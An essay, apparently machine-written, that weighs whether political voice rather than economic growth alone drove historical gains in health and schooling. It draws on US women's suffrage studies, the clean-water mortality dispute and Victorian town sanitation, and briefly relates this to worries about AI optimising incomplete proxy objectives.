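# Political voice and the benefits credited to economic growth: evidence from votes, unions and regulation, and what it implies for AI

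## What growth is said to show, and how the role of political voice can be tested

Political voice is the set of means by which people affected by a decision can make the decision-maker respond: voting, organising, striking, suing and petitioning. Historians and economists have long disagreed about how much of the past two centuries' gains in health, safety and air quality came from political voice, and how much came from economic growth itself. In the United States, life expectancy at birth rose from 47 years in 1900 to 78 in the early 2000s (Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney, *The Determinants of Mortality*, 2006). Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of output, does not count those extra years. The co-benefits of growth are gains like this one, which accompanied rising output but are not measured by it.

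The disagreement also bears on artificial intelligence through a general worry about optimisers, meaning any person, institution or machine that picks actions to score as high as possible on an objective. Usually nobody can write down everything that matters, so the optimiser works towards a proxy objective, a measurable target that captures only part of what people want. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, gives GDP as a proxy for welfare and test scores as a proxy for education. Because time and money are limited, an optimiser can raise its score by moving them from unmeasured goods to the measured one. Mild optimisation of the proxy may do no harm, or even help, but under conditions that theorists have worked out formally, hard optimisation continues this shift until little remains of the good that the proxy omits. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Neth quotes,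 compares the outcome to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Neth's own example is a university department that maximises its publication count by flooding journals with variations of one paper.

### The argument from growth and the reply from voice

The history of growth looks like evidence against this worry. Firms and governments have pursued output hard for two hundred years, and output doesn't include health, safety or clean air. If pursuing an incomplete objective hard ruined whatever it left out, the richest countries should be among the worst places to live. Yet people in rich countries live longer than their great-grandparents did, work in safer places and, in many cities, breathe cleaner air.

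*Economic growth is enough and only economic growth is enough* (Pritchett and Lewis, 2026) is the most forceful recent statement of the facts behind this argument. Pritchett and Lewis built indices of the basics of material wellbeing, such as nutrition, shelter, schooling and survival, for 167 countries. Differences in GDP per head accounted statistically for 81 to 85 per cent of the variation in these indices. No poor country scored high, and only one rich country, Equatorial Guinea, scored low. To look for a measure that would break the pattern, they then generated 100,000 indices from randomly chosen indicators and weights. Even for the index with the weakest relationship to GDP per head, GDP per head accounted for about a third of the variation.

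That weakest index put more than a third of its weight on exposure to fine particles in the air. None of the environmental measures counted as a basic under the main method, which keeps only measures that move closely with the others. GDP per head accounted for under 9 per cent of the variation in exposure to air pollution, and emissions got steadily worse as income rose. The growth record is therefore weakest for a harm that producers impose on other people. Water and sanitation complicate this conclusion, because they track income closely (78 per cent) even though few households can build their own sewer.

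The development economist Lant Pritchett (2024) writes that the link from growth to wellbeing is "a fact, but not a theorem". His lecture slides from the same month, *To achieve big development goals (the kind you should have) economic growth is necessary* (Pritchett 2024), describe a productive economy, a capable state and a "responsive polity" as together sufficient for high wellbeing. Critics of the growth argument think something close to the last of these produced much of the benefit credited to growth.

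A similar argument to the one about growth appears in the debate over AI. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* takes a standard argument that advanced AI would be catastrophic and replaces the AI systems with corporations. The new version seems to imply that corporations will destroy the world, which few people believe, so the original may prove too much. AI Impacts also offers the reply that corporations consist of humans, who can partly restrain them, but adds that the original argument would then need to mention this difference. By contrast, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue what people actually want, is also an economic problem, because companies are developing AI inside a system based on growth.

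The reply based on political voice is that health and safety did improve, but nobody was maximising output alone. People who suffered harms that owners or officials had left out of their objectives could vote officials out, stop work or go to court, and so forced them to take those harms into account. If so, the history of growth shows what optimisers do under pressure from the people they harm. We could learn little from it about an optimiser under no such pressure.

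Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, tell a British version of this story. Power looms greatly raised output per worker in cotton weaving, but between 1806 and 1820 the real wages of handloom weavers fell by more than half and those of cotton factory workers fell by about 10 per cent. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Prosperity spread more widely after about 1850, as voting rights expanded and unions gained the power to negotiate pay and conditions. But Acemoglu and Johnson also say that railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work in the same decades, which raised the demand for labour. The British case makes the reply plausible, but because both changes happened together in one country, it can't show how much political voice contributed to the wider prosperity.

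### Income, knowledge and voice

The income effect is the tendency of richer people to want and pay for more health, safety and clean surroundings. New knowledge can bring the same improvements even when incomes stay the same, as when doctors learn that dirty water spreads cholera. Political voice gives decision-makers a reason to act, which they may lack even when they know about a harm and have the money to prevent it.

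Researchers have worked most on separating the effects of income from those of knowledge, using a graph that the demographer Samuel Preston drew in 1975. It plots countries' life expectancy against their income per head. A country that only grows richer moves along the curve, while better methods of controlling disease lift the whole curve. Preston estimated that income alone produced only about 15 per cent of the rise in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Cutler and colleagues point out that China in 2000 had the income of the United States in the 1880s but the life expectancy of the United States in 1970.

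The timing supports the same conclusion. Easterlin, in *How Beneficent is the Market?*, dates the rapid rise in life expectancy to about 1871 in England and Wales and about 1875 in Sweden, although modern economic growth began about 75 years apart in the two countries. The case that higher incomes lengthened lives rests partly on work by the physician Thomas McKeown, who observed that deaths from tuberculosis fell by 80 per cent before any effective treatment existed and credited better nutrition. His critics replied that ruling out medicine does not establish that food was the cause. Prados de la Escosura (2022), in *Health, income, and the preston curve*, finds that gains in life expectancy over the past 150 years as a whole depended on both growth and medical knowledge.

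Knowledge still has to be applied, and Easterlin concludes that public action was essential to controlling infectious disease because markets did a poor job of supplying clean water, waste disposal and vaccination. But a government can act without hearing from the people it protects. Cutler and colleagues, for example, mention Chinese authorities who forced whole villages to help fight mosquitoes. Evidence that public works saved lives therefore does not establish that voters, unions or plaintiffs brought about those works.

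### A factory and its neighbours

A small model shows how the three explanations fit together. A town has one factory. Its owners gain b·x − x²/2 from output x, where b stands for how profitable production is. The smoke causes x²/2 units of sickness among the residents, so doubling output quadruples the sickness. Residents value each unit of sickness at k. Whoever sets the factory's output gives the residents' loss a weight w, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means counting it as fully as the owners' gain. The decision-maker picks x to maximise

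b·x − x²/2 − w·k·x²/2,

and the solution is x = b/(1 + w·k).

At first, b = 10 and k = 1. Growth then raises b to 14. Later the residents, now richer, value their health at k = 3.

| | Output, w = 0 | Sickness, w = 0 | Output, w = 1 | Sickness, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 10, k = 1 | 10 | 50 | 5 | 12.5 |
| b = 14, k = 1 | 14 | 98 | 7 | 24.5 |
| b = 14, k = 3 | 14 | 98 | 3.5 | about 6.1 |

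Growth on its own makes both towns sicker. In the town where the decision-maker gives weight to the residents, the income effect then more than reverses the damage. Sickness ends at half its original level, and the owners' gain still rises from 37.5 to about 42.9. Someone who saw only this town before and after would find more wealth and less illness, and might well credit the wealth. In the town where w = 0, the residents' new concern for their health changes nothing because the decision-maker gives it no weight.

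Higher income is enough to get a family more of a good it can buy for itself, such as food. Clean air over a town is a public good, which many people use at once and cannot easily buy alone. For the income effect to work on shared harms such as air pollution, there must be a channel through which residents' greater willingness to pay reaches the person who decides. Money did not always help even with water, which people could buy, because water that looked pure could carry disease. Easterlin notes that the rich in nineteenth-century cities therefore had no assurance of safe water.

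New knowledge fits into the same model. Suppose an engineer invents a filter that halves the sickness at any level of output. If the filter also saves fuel, the owners install it for their own benefit, and sickness at b = 14 falls from 98 to 49 even with w = 0. If it only costs money, they don't install it. A decision-maker with w = 1 and k = 1 would pay up to about 16 for it, in the same units as the owners' gain. They would then let output rise, so sickness would fall only from 24.5 to about 21.8.

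How much credit goes to income and how much to voice depends on which rises first, because k and w multiply each other. In the town with b = 14, sickness falls from 98 at k = 1 and w = 0 to 6.1 at k = 3 and w = 1. If k rises first, sickness stays at 98 until w rises, so voice seems to deserve all the credit. If w rises first, sickness falls to 24.5, and the rise in k then removes another 18.4, a fifth of the total fall.

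### Channels other than politics

Wages, like voting and protest, can raise the weight on the residents' loss. Suppose the people who fall ill are the factory's own workers, who know the risk and could work elsewhere. The owners then have to pay them extra to stay. If the extra pay equals the workers' loss from the sickness, the owners choose the same output as a decision-maker with w = 1. Wage premiums for dangerous jobs exist, and economists use them to estimate what people would pay for a lower risk of death, though Cutler and colleagues call the resulting extrapolations "admittedly heroic".

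This channel depends on workers having somewhere else to work, which most of Britain's handloom weavers lacked. Acemoglu and Johnson report that cotton factories expanded too slowly in the first two decades of the nineteenth century to absorb many of them. They also cite contemporary reports that factory owners agreed not to hire workers who had quit other employers in the area. A wage premium also doesn't compensate a child who lives downwind of a factory but doesn't work there.

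People can also escape the smoke by moving away, which puts pressure on the owners if they lose workers or tenants. In industrial England, people mostly moved into the smoke. Szreter's *Health and Wealth* describes migrants who came to the factory cities for higher wages and, with their wives and children, often faced higher death rates. The wage channel could explain this as families accepting danger for money, though that is hard to apply to the children, who had no say in the decision.

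The residents could also pay the owners to produce less. At b = 14 and k = 1, cutting output from 14 to 7 would cost the owners 24.5, and the reduction in sickness would be worth 73.5 to the residents. Any payment between those two sums leaves both sides better off. Richer residents could offer more, so the income effect could reduce the factory's output without politics. In a town of a thousand people, though, each resident does best if the other 999 pay, and somebody has to organise the collection.

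Giving residents a legal right to clean air would change who pays whom, but it would not remove the difficulty of negotiating with so many people. Easterlin gives the example of infectious disease, where a person who had to sue everyone who sneezed nearby would have no time for anything else. He adds that nobody could have defined a right not to be infected before people knew how disease spread. Residents who rely on the courts to make an owner negotiate are also using one of the forms of political voice.

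### Why correlations cannot settle the matter, and what can

In the model, b, k, w and the state of knowledge can each change separately. In actual countries they tend to rise together, and richer places usually have more doctors, better-informed residents and governments that answer to more people. We would therefore expect wealth and health to be correlated whether income, knowledge, voice or some combination of them improved health. Causation can also run from health to wealth. Cutler and colleagues discuss the possibility that falling child mortality enlarges the population and so lowers income per head for a time, which could hide a real benefit of growth. That might help to explain why changes in income and changes in life expectancy were almost unrelated across countries between 1960 and 2000, even though their levels were strongly correlated.

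A better test needs a case in which one factor changes and the others stay the same. A natural experiment can provide this, because it is a change that reaches some places or people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. In 1854 the physician John Snow compared cholera deaths among households that bought water from two different companies, one of which supplied water contaminated with human waste. To the extent that the two sets of customers were otherwise alike, the difference in deaths came from the water. A test of political voice similarly has to isolate a change in w, such as one caused by a law that gives some people the vote while incomes and medical knowledge go on as before.

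Difference-in-differences is one way to use such a law. Suppose a reform extends the vote in some towns and not in others. Infant deaths per thousand births fall from 150 to 120 in the reformed towns and from 140 to 125 elsewhere. The fall is 30 in the reformed towns and 15 in the others, so the estimated effect of the reform is 15 fewer deaths per thousand births. Subtracting the second change removes whatever affected both groups equally, including national growth and new medicines. The estimate is right only if deaths would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the reform. Researchers check whether the two groups followed parallel trends in earlier years, but this can't rule out a clean-up campaign that happened to start in the reformed towns in the same year as the reform.

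Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. Suppose the law grants an elected health board to every town with at least 10,000 inhabitants. Towns of 9,900 and 10,100 people should hardly differ in wealth or medical knowledge, but only the larger ones get a board. A sudden drop in deaths at the cutoff is good evidence that the boards saved lives, provided towns could not manipulate their population counts and no other law used the same threshold. The result applies to towns of around 10,000 people and may not hold for a large city.

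Both methods measure the effect of a legal change, which may not alter how much weight officials give to the sick. New voters may prefer low local taxes to a new sewer, and Szreter warns that extending democracy does not necessarily benefit health. The effect can depend as much on who gains the vote, and what they want from it, as on how many people gain it.

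## Votes for women and child survival in the United States

American states gave women the vote at widely different times. Wyoming did so in 1869 and Utah in 1870, while both were territories. Colorado and Idaho followed in the 1890s, and another 25 states acted between 1910 and 1919. In 1920 the Nineteenth Amendment extended the vote to women in the other 19 states.

In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), the economist Grant Miller tested whether child deaths in a state fell just after its women gained the vote. He used a difference-in-differences method, comparing deaths in that state with deaths in other states and with the state's own long-run trend. He expected an effect because earlier research suggested that women put more weight than men on children's welfare and on public goods.

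Grant Miller found that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent after women gained the vote, or about 20,000 fewer child deaths a year nationwide. In his account, legislators changed how they voted, and local governments spent more on public health, which paid for door-to-door campaigns that taught families about hygiene. The decline was entirely in deaths from childhood infections that hygiene affects.

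In 1900 about one city child in five died before the age of five, and by the late 1930s that risk had dropped by 65 per cent. *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2006), an earlier draft of the paper, calculated that suffrage explains nearly 10 per cent of the decline in child mortality between 1900 and 1930. The rest of the decline had other causes, some of which may also have involved political voice, since men voted throughout the period and women's associations lobbied long before their members could vote.

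### Legislators and city budgets

Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018), in *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education*, find that votes cast in presidential elections, relative to the adult population, rose by 56 per cent in the year after a state passed its suffrage law. Women still voted at about half the rate of men. In 1999, the economists John Lott and Lawrence Kenny had also used the different dates at which states adopted suffrage, to help explain why American government began to grow when it did. They too found higher turnout, and more support in Congress for the reforms of the Progressive movement, which campaigned for labour laws, public health and cleaner government.

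The *Online Data Appendix Supplement* to Miller's published paper reports that senators cast about 26 per cent more progressive votes after their state enfranchised women, while House members' voting did not change. Kose and colleagues found that senators who served both before and after suffrage stopped voting against progressive bills and abstained instead. The extra votes in favour came from newly elected senators.

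Senators' votes show that politicians noticed the new voters, but senators did not set city health budgets, so evidence that local health spending rose has to come from local accounts. Summarising the published estimates, Kose and colleagues report that after suffrage public spending rose by up to 36 per cent on health and up to 24 per cent on social programmes. Miller's 2006 draft gave a lower figure for health spending, about 20 per cent.

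The size of the rise depends on what counts as health spending. The *Online Data Appendix Supplement* divides city budgets into census categories. Running costs for "charities, hospitals, and corrections", which include prisons and poor relief, rose by about 57 per cent, or about 35 per cent in a stricter comparison that allows for each region's own ups and downs. Running costs for "health conservation and sanitation", which might be expected to include hygiene campaigns, rose by only about 6 per cent, and in the stricter comparison the increase is too small to distinguish from zero. Total capital spending by cities hardly changed. Women's votes therefore seem to have raised spending on services such as hospitals more than on pipes and sewers.

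Many of the early laws also gave women only partial voting rights. About a dozen states, most of them in the Midwest, let women vote for president but not in all other elections, and Arkansas and Texas let them vote only in primaries. The right to vote for president gave women no direct influence over mayors. When Miller reclassified these states by the date women gained full voting rights, the estimates for city hospitals and child deaths changed little.

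### Hygiene campaigns and the Sheppard-Towner Act

By 1900 bacteriologists had shown that microbes cause many childhood illnesses, and families could act on this at home by boiling milk and water, washing hands and food, breastfeeding, and keeping meat cold. Women's associations had enough members to spread this advice. Their political argument for doing so, which they called "municipal housekeeping," was that a city was a larger home and needed the same care.

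The regressions in Miller's paper cover money and deaths but not home visits, so the part of the argument about the campaigns depends on historians' accounts. Evidence from Denmark makes it plausible that home visits save lives. Denmark introduced visits by nurses district by district between 1937 and 1949, and *Tracing the Genetic Footprints of the UK National Health Service* (2026) cites estimates that the programme reduced infant mortality by 9 to 17 per cent. However, the Danish visitors were trained nurses in a national programme, and American campaigns varied much more.

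The largest American campaign began with the federal Children's Bureau. Congress created the bureau in 1912 to investigate the welfare of children, after several years of pressure from organisations that *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* describes as an infant-health movement. In 1918 the bureau published figures ranking the United States eleventh among leading industrial nations for infant survival and fourteenth for maternal deaths. Jeannette Rankin of Montana, the first woman in Congress, introduced a bill that year to help states teach mothers about infant care. Congress did not pass such a measure, the Sheppard-Towner Act, until 1921, the year after the Nineteenth Amendment. The act gave the bureau more than a million dollars a year for five years.

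Nobody yet knew how women would vote. They might vote as a bloc, or stay outside the regular parties. Miller quotes the historian Stanley Lemons, who wrote that the "principal force moving Congress was fear of being punished at the polls". Politicians had some reason for this fear. In Virginia's 1921 election for governor, the League of Women Voters opposed George Tucker, who had fought against women's suffrage, and he lost heavily. Over seven years the Children's Bureau ran 183,252 health conferences, set up 2,978 permanent prenatal centres and visited more than three million homes.

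Later in the decade it became clear that women did not vote as a bloc. In 1927 Congress extended the programme for only two more years, and in 1929 it let the funding end. The American Medical Association had opposed the Act from early on, so its opposition alone does not explain why Congress passed the law in 1921 and abandoned it eight years later. But national politics had also turned against federal welfare spending, and the history of one law is not enough to tell how much each change mattered.

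Women had the same legal right to vote in 1929 as in 1921, but politicians' expectations of how they would use it had changed. In the factory model, this is a fall in w, the weight the decision-maker gives to the residents' losses. Morgan-Collins (2018) likewise argues that suffrage changed election results only where a strong women's movement had organised the new voters, and notes that some of the early gains were later reversed.

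Women could also get results by organising before they had the vote. The R Street Institute's *Maternal Health, Dissent, and Democracy* describes women's associations that lobbied states to help mothers, and mentions New York City's Bureau of Child Hygiene, which opened about a decade before women in New York State could vote. Comparing a state just before and just after suffrage therefore leaves out much of the influence women already had.

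### Which children survived

Miller's estimates differ a good deal by age. The table converts the main results in the *Online Data Appendix Supplement* into percentages.

| Age at death | Change in girls' deaths | Change in boys' deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | −6% | −4% |
| 1–4 | −8% | −7% |
| 5–9 | −11% | −12% |
| 10–14 | −14% | −11% |
| 15–19 | −8% | −10% |
| 20–24 | −3% | −7% |

The clearest improvements are among school-age children. For infants, boys aged one to four and people in their early twenties, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. This pattern is slightly at odds with an explanation based on campaigns that told mothers to breastfeed and boil milk, since infants should have gained most from that advice.

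The causes of death fit the explanation better, though not perfectly. Deaths from diphtheria and meningitis each fell by about 21 per cent, and deaths from diarrhoea among children under two fell by about 11 per cent. Deaths from cancer, heart disease, accidents and suicide did not clearly change. If suffrage had merely coincided with a general improvement in living conditions, deaths from a wider range of causes might have fallen.

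Typhoid, which often spreads through dirty water, did not clearly decline either. Diphtheria and meningitis spread mainly through coughs and close contact, so washing and boiling would do less against them than against diarrhoea. Doctors already had serum treatments for both diseases, and the large rise in city spending was in the category that included hospitals. Some of the children may have survived because they were treated, not because a visitor had taught their mothers about germs. Women's votes could explain their survival in either case, but treatment would be a different mechanism from the one Miller describes.

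Chance could also account for some of the pattern. The appendix reports tests for 19 causes of death. Even if suffrage had no effect on any of them, about two would be expected to pass the loosest of the usual statistical thresholds, and three did. Only meningitis passed the stricter threshold that researchers normally require. Its decline largely disappears after adjusting for changes in states' populations and economies, though the result for diphtheria remains.

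### Tests of the timing

Some historical evidence suggests that the timing of suffrage had little to do with children's health. Strong suffrage movements often failed while weaker ones succeeded, and Wyoming's otherwise conservative governor reportedly signed the 1869 law because he had enjoyed a women's meeting as a boy in Ohio. Miller also found no link between when women gained the vote and when other reforms of the period passed, such as mothers' pensions, child labour laws, minimum wages for women and prohibition. Child deaths did not rise or fall unusually in the years just before a suffrage law.

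Failed attempts at suffrage provide another check. If enthusiasm for reform, rather than the vote itself, had reduced child deaths, they should also have fallen after a failed referendum or constitutional convention. The *Online Data Appendix Supplement* reports such a fall in only one age group, girls aged 15 to 19. A third check compares states that chose suffrage with those that had it imposed on them. Deaths did not fall significantly more in one group than in the other, but the margins of error are nearly as large as the effect of suffrage itself, so this comparison could easily miss an important difference.

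The results come mostly from suffrage laws passed between 1910 and 1920, because national death statistics begin in 1900, when women in Wyoming, Utah, Colorado and Idaho could already vote, and at first covered only ten states. If the states that enfranchised women only in 1920 are removed, most of the estimated effects for older children shrink but do not disappear. For boys aged five to nine, however, an estimated 12 per cent fall in deaths becomes a slight rise.

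Kose and colleagues assembled new records of deaths by race and found a more direct problem. Of the 19 characteristics of states and cities they checked, four appeared to be changing already before suffrage, when about one would be expected to by chance at the usual significance threshold. Deaths among white children under five were already falling by about 5 per cent a year. Manufacturing wages were rising by about 2 per cent a year and the number of doctors per head by about 4 per cent. Someone who credits growth or medical knowledge for the fall in deaths would look for higher wages and more doctors. Miller's method subtracts each state's long-run trend, which should remove most of a steady decline in deaths, but not one that sped up in the years around suffrage.

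Miller's method can also misjudge the effect of suffrage because states adopted it at different times, a problem econometricians worked out mainly after the paper appeared. Suppose suffrage cuts a state's child deaths by 5 per cent at first and by 10 per cent once health programmes have grown. A state that adopts suffrage in 1920 sees its deaths fall by 5 per cent the next year. If Miller's method compares it with a state that adopted suffrage in 1917, where deaths fall by another 3 per cent in the same year, the estimated effect of the 1920 law is only 2 per cent. If the early state's gains are fading instead, the method overstates the effect. Every state had women voters after 1920, but the study's death records run to 1936, so all the comparisons in those later years are between states that had already changed their laws.

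Newer methods avoid this problem by comparing each reforming state only with states that have not yet reformed. Kose and colleagues discuss the problem in their work on schooling, and their estimates of the effect at each age, which are less exposed to it, give similar results. Miller's mortality results need the same kind of test. That test could not use the years after 1920 and would have to rely on the few states whose records begin early enough, so its estimates might well be imprecise.

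### The dispute over clean water

Women's votes could have saved children by raising public health spending only if that spending saved lives in this period. Economists have argued about this most in the case of city water. In 2005 Miller and the economist David Cutler studied 13 large American cities and concluded that clean water explained 43 per cent of the fall in overall mortality between 1900 and 1936, and 74 per cent of the fall in infant mortality. Other researchers relied heavily on these figures.

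*Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2022) extended the study to 25 cities and added other measures, such as sewage treatment and bacterial standards for milk. Filtering the water was associated with 11 to 12 per cent fewer infant deaths. None of the other measures seemed to contribute to the decline.

Part of the disagreement came from mistakes in the data. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019), in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, checked the data Cutler and Miller had shared and found that 79 of the 410 counts of infant deaths were wrong. Correcting these errors reduced the estimated effect of filtration on infant deaths from about 35 per cent to about 12 per cent. Cutler and Miller (2020) accepted the corrections in *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"*.

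The argument about overall mortality is harder to settle. Death rates depend on population, which has to be estimated for the years between censuses. Cutler and Miller used official figures that put Detroit's population at just over 600,000 in 1917. Drawing a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses gives more than 800,000, which lowers the city's death rate that year by about a quarter. Using the straight-line method throughout reduces the estimated effect of filtration on overall mortality from about 12 per cent to about 8. Anderson and colleagues prefer further changes to the method and the sample, which reduce the estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero.

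The two teams also chose different years as the start of clean water. Philadelphia, for instance, opened its filtration plants one at a time between 1902 and 1909. Cutler and Miller tried all 8,192 combinations of the two sets of dates and found that none moved the effect on overall mortality outside their original margin of error. They still attribute 38 per cent of the decline in overall mortality to clean water. But with the other team's dates, their estimate for infants falls to about 5 per cent and is no longer statistically significant.

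The economists Marcella Alsan and Claudia Goldin found that neither clean water nor sewers alone reduced child deaths in Massachusetts, but the two together cut them by about 23 per cent. *Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effect in Percentage Points under Heterogeneity* (2024) re-estimated the effect with a method that lets it differ between towns, and found a fall of about 38 per cent. That evidence comes from systems built in the 1890s and early 1900s. Anderson and colleagues say that their findings apply only to the cities and years they studied. Public works could have mattered greatly in the nineteenth century even if they added little after 1900.

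None of this directly affects the main figures in Miller's suffrage study, which used death counts for whole states. The errors were in records of infant deaths in 13 cities. Suffrage also had no clear effect on typhoid or on cities' capital spending, so waterworks probably weren't an important link between women's votes and children's survival.

Other findings from the same dispute give mixed evidence on the hygiene campaigns. NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, a summary by Anderson, Charles and Rees of their research, reports that water filtration cut deaths from diarrhoea among small children by 15 per cent in the cooler months but had little effect from June to September, when most of these deaths occurred. Summer diarrhoea therefore seems to have spread through food or personal contact, which home visitors could have taught families about. But better refrigeration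 and nutrition could also explain its decline.

The evidence from the campaign against tuberculosis is less encouraging. Like the hygiene campaigns, it distributed advice on a mass scale, and reformers added bans on spitting and shared drinking cups. Across more than 500 towns and cities, requiring doctors to report cases and opening a state sanatorium each reduced tuberculosis deaths modestly, but there was little evidence that any other measure helped. A government that responds to voters can still spend money on measures that do not work. In an article for the Cato Institute, Anderson, Charles and Rees suggest that better living conditions and nutrition are more likely to explain the fall in urban mortality, which would mean that growth deserves much of the credit after all.

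### Schooling and the limits of the franchise

Education data can show longer-term effects than death records, because adults could later report how much schooling they had received as children. Kose and colleagues used censuses from 1940 to 1960 to compare people born in the same region and year who were different ages when their home states gave women the vote. Most people over 15 at that time had already left school, so suffrage should not have affected their education, and on the whole it did not.

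Black children who grew up entirely under women's suffrage gained about 0.9 years of schooling, on top of a pre-suffrage average of 5.2 years. White children gained about one year in the South and 0.3 to 0.5 years in the Northeast and West. The average effect across all children was close to zero because most were white children outside the South, who already stayed in school longer.

School spending rose by about 14 per cent within five years of suffrage, and by 23 per cent in southern cities. Unlike Miller's mortality results, the schooling results passed a demanding test of timing, because the gains were larger in states that had women's suffrage imposed on them.

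The gains for Black children in the South are surprising, because literacy tests, poll taxes and fear of violence kept most of their mothers from voting. Kose and colleagues explain the gains by how school money was divided. When a county's school spending rose by 10 per cent, spending on white schools rose by about 10 per cent and spending on Black schools by 5 to 6 per cent. Black schools started with so little that even the smaller increase could keep children in class for longer. But for Black southerners, the extra schooling did not lead to higher adult earnings.

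In *Municipal Housekeeping*, the economists Celeste Carruthers and Marianne Wanamaker attribute up to a third of the growth in public school spending between 1920 and 1940 to the Nineteenth Amendment, but emphasise that white schools gained far more than Black schools. They argue that women's suffrage widened the racial gap in school funding and delayed progress for Black children. The two studies agree that people without a vote can benefit from other people's votes when both groups depend on the same budget, but the people who control that budget decide how much reaches them.

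### Sulfa drugs and deaths in childbirth

In Miller's data, the estimated effect of women's suffrage on deaths in childbirth is almost exactly zero, even though mothers would seem to be the first people to gain from women's votes. Infections caused about 40 per cent of maternal deaths, and doctors could do little to treat them until 1937, when sulfa drugs, the first effective medicines against bacterial infection, arrived.

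Bhalotra, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Maternal Mortality and Women's Political Voice*, asked whether mothers gained more from the drugs in states that had given women the vote before 1920. For years before the drugs arrived, maternal mortality in these states had been a steady 11 per cent lower than elsewhere. Six years after they arrived, the gap had widened to 26 per cent, so deaths had fallen by about 15 per cent more in the early-suffrage states. In 1936 the rates were similar in Colorado, where women had voted since 1893, and Alabama, where they had voted only since 1920, at 710 and 740 deaths per 100,000 births. By 1950 the rate was 80 in Colorado and 170 in Alabama.

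A hypothetical example shows how political voice and medicine could work together. Suppose a drug would prevent 40 of every 100 maternal deaths if every mother who needed it received it. In a state that pays more attention to mothers, it reaches three-quarters of those who need it and prevents 30 deaths. In another state, it reaches half and prevents 20. A comparison of the two states in 1936, before the drug existed, would have found no effect of political voice. Crediting the drug alone would overlook how the first state's greater attention to mothers helped prevent 10 more deaths, a third of the lives saved there.

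Wealthier states with better hospitals might have adopted new drugs faster whether or not women had political influence. To test this, Bhalotra and colleagues looked at childhood pneumonia, which sulfa drugs also treated, and found that deaths from it fell equally fast in both groups of states. A general advantage in income or medical care should have affected pneumonia deaths too, so this is good evidence that the difference had something to do with mothers specifically. The estimates are similar but less precise when the comparison allows for separate changes in each region.

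It is harder to explain how early suffrage could have had this effect. Women in every state had been voting for at least 17 years by the time the drugs arrived. The early group also combines Colorado with states that acted only a year or two before the Nineteenth Amendment, and such a short head start can hardly have made much difference by 1937. Bhalotra and colleagues could not observe how many mothers received the drugs in each state. They did find that women's share of US Senate seats between 1937 and 1943 was 1.8 percentage points higher in early-suffrage states, but the average share was only 1.4 per cent, so this result depends on a handful of senators.

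## Sewers, water and the vote in Victorian towns

Victorian England and Wales provide a more direct test of whether voters will pay for clean water and drains than the American states do, because elected town councils were responsible for sanitation and had to raise most of the money from local taxpayers. The share of men who could vote for these councils also differed greatly between towns and grew in steps over several decades.

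By 1851 more than half the population of England and Wales lived in settlements of at least 2,500 people, and by the 1890s about 80 per cent did. The table shows life expectancy at birth in the central districts of seven large towns, as reported in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport 2020).

| Town | 1838–44 | 1861–70 | 1891–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | 27 | 25 | 30 |
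| Manchester | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| Bristol | 33 | 36 | 43 |
| Newcastle | 35 | 34 | 42 |
| Sheffield | 35 | 33 | 39 |
| Birmingham | 36 | 35 | 38 |
| Bradford | 38 | 36 | 44 |
| Average | 33 | 33 | 39 |

Life expectancy in these towns was no higher in the 1860s than around 1840, even though real wages were rising. Earlier, between about 1760 and 1820, life expectancy had risen as industry expanded and towns grew quickly, partly because inoculation and then vaccination brought smallpox under control. National life expectancy then hardly changed until the 1870s.

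Councils could build waterworks, sewers and streets, but could not legally provide schools or welfare. Central government grants made up no more than about 5 per cent of their budgets. Their main income was the rates, a local tax on property, so a council that wanted a sewer usually had to ask its voters to pay for it.

### Better food or better politics

Thomas McKeown credited the later fall in deaths mainly to better food. He sorted deaths by how each disease spread and found that airborne diseases accounted for more of the decline than diseases carried by water or food. Sewers do not stop airborne diseases from spreading, and doctors had few effective treatments, so he concluded that people had become more resistant because they were better fed. If he was right, the decline was due mostly to economic growth and owed very little to town politics.

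Chapman (2017), in *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861–1900*, summarises two objections to McKeown's argument. The first is that sanitary reform could reduce overcrowding, which helps airborne diseases to spread. The second is that McKeown grouped together airborne diseases whose death rates moved differently. After separating them, the historian Simon Szreter argued that the diseases of poor sanitation mattered most to the decline in mortality.

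Some of the improvement after 1870 may have had little to do with food, sewers or votes. Davenport reports that scarlet fever caused 13 to 15 per cent of deaths among children aged one to four between 1851 and 1880, but less than 4 per cent in the 1880s. Most historians of the disease think that the bacteria became more dangerous in the 1830s, and a later change in the bacteria could explain much of the fall.

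Szreter attributes the timing of sanitary reform to who controlled the town councils. Until 1835, small, wealthy groups ran the towns. The Municipal Reform Act of that year gave the vote to people with moderate property, and power passed to what he calls a "shopocracy" of small ratepayers. For a generation, they supported only low spending. Parliament tried to encourage sanitary works with the Public Health Act of 1848, but most towns resisted.

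In Szreter's account, the deadlock ended after an 1869 reform let many more working men vote in council elections. The industrialist Joseph Chamberlain realised that in Birmingham he could offer these new voters a spending programme without needing the shopkeepers' support. Large employers would get a healthier workforce, workers would get healthier streets, and the shopkeepers would have to help pay. On this account, extending democracy helped sanitation after 1869, although it had delayed it after 1835.

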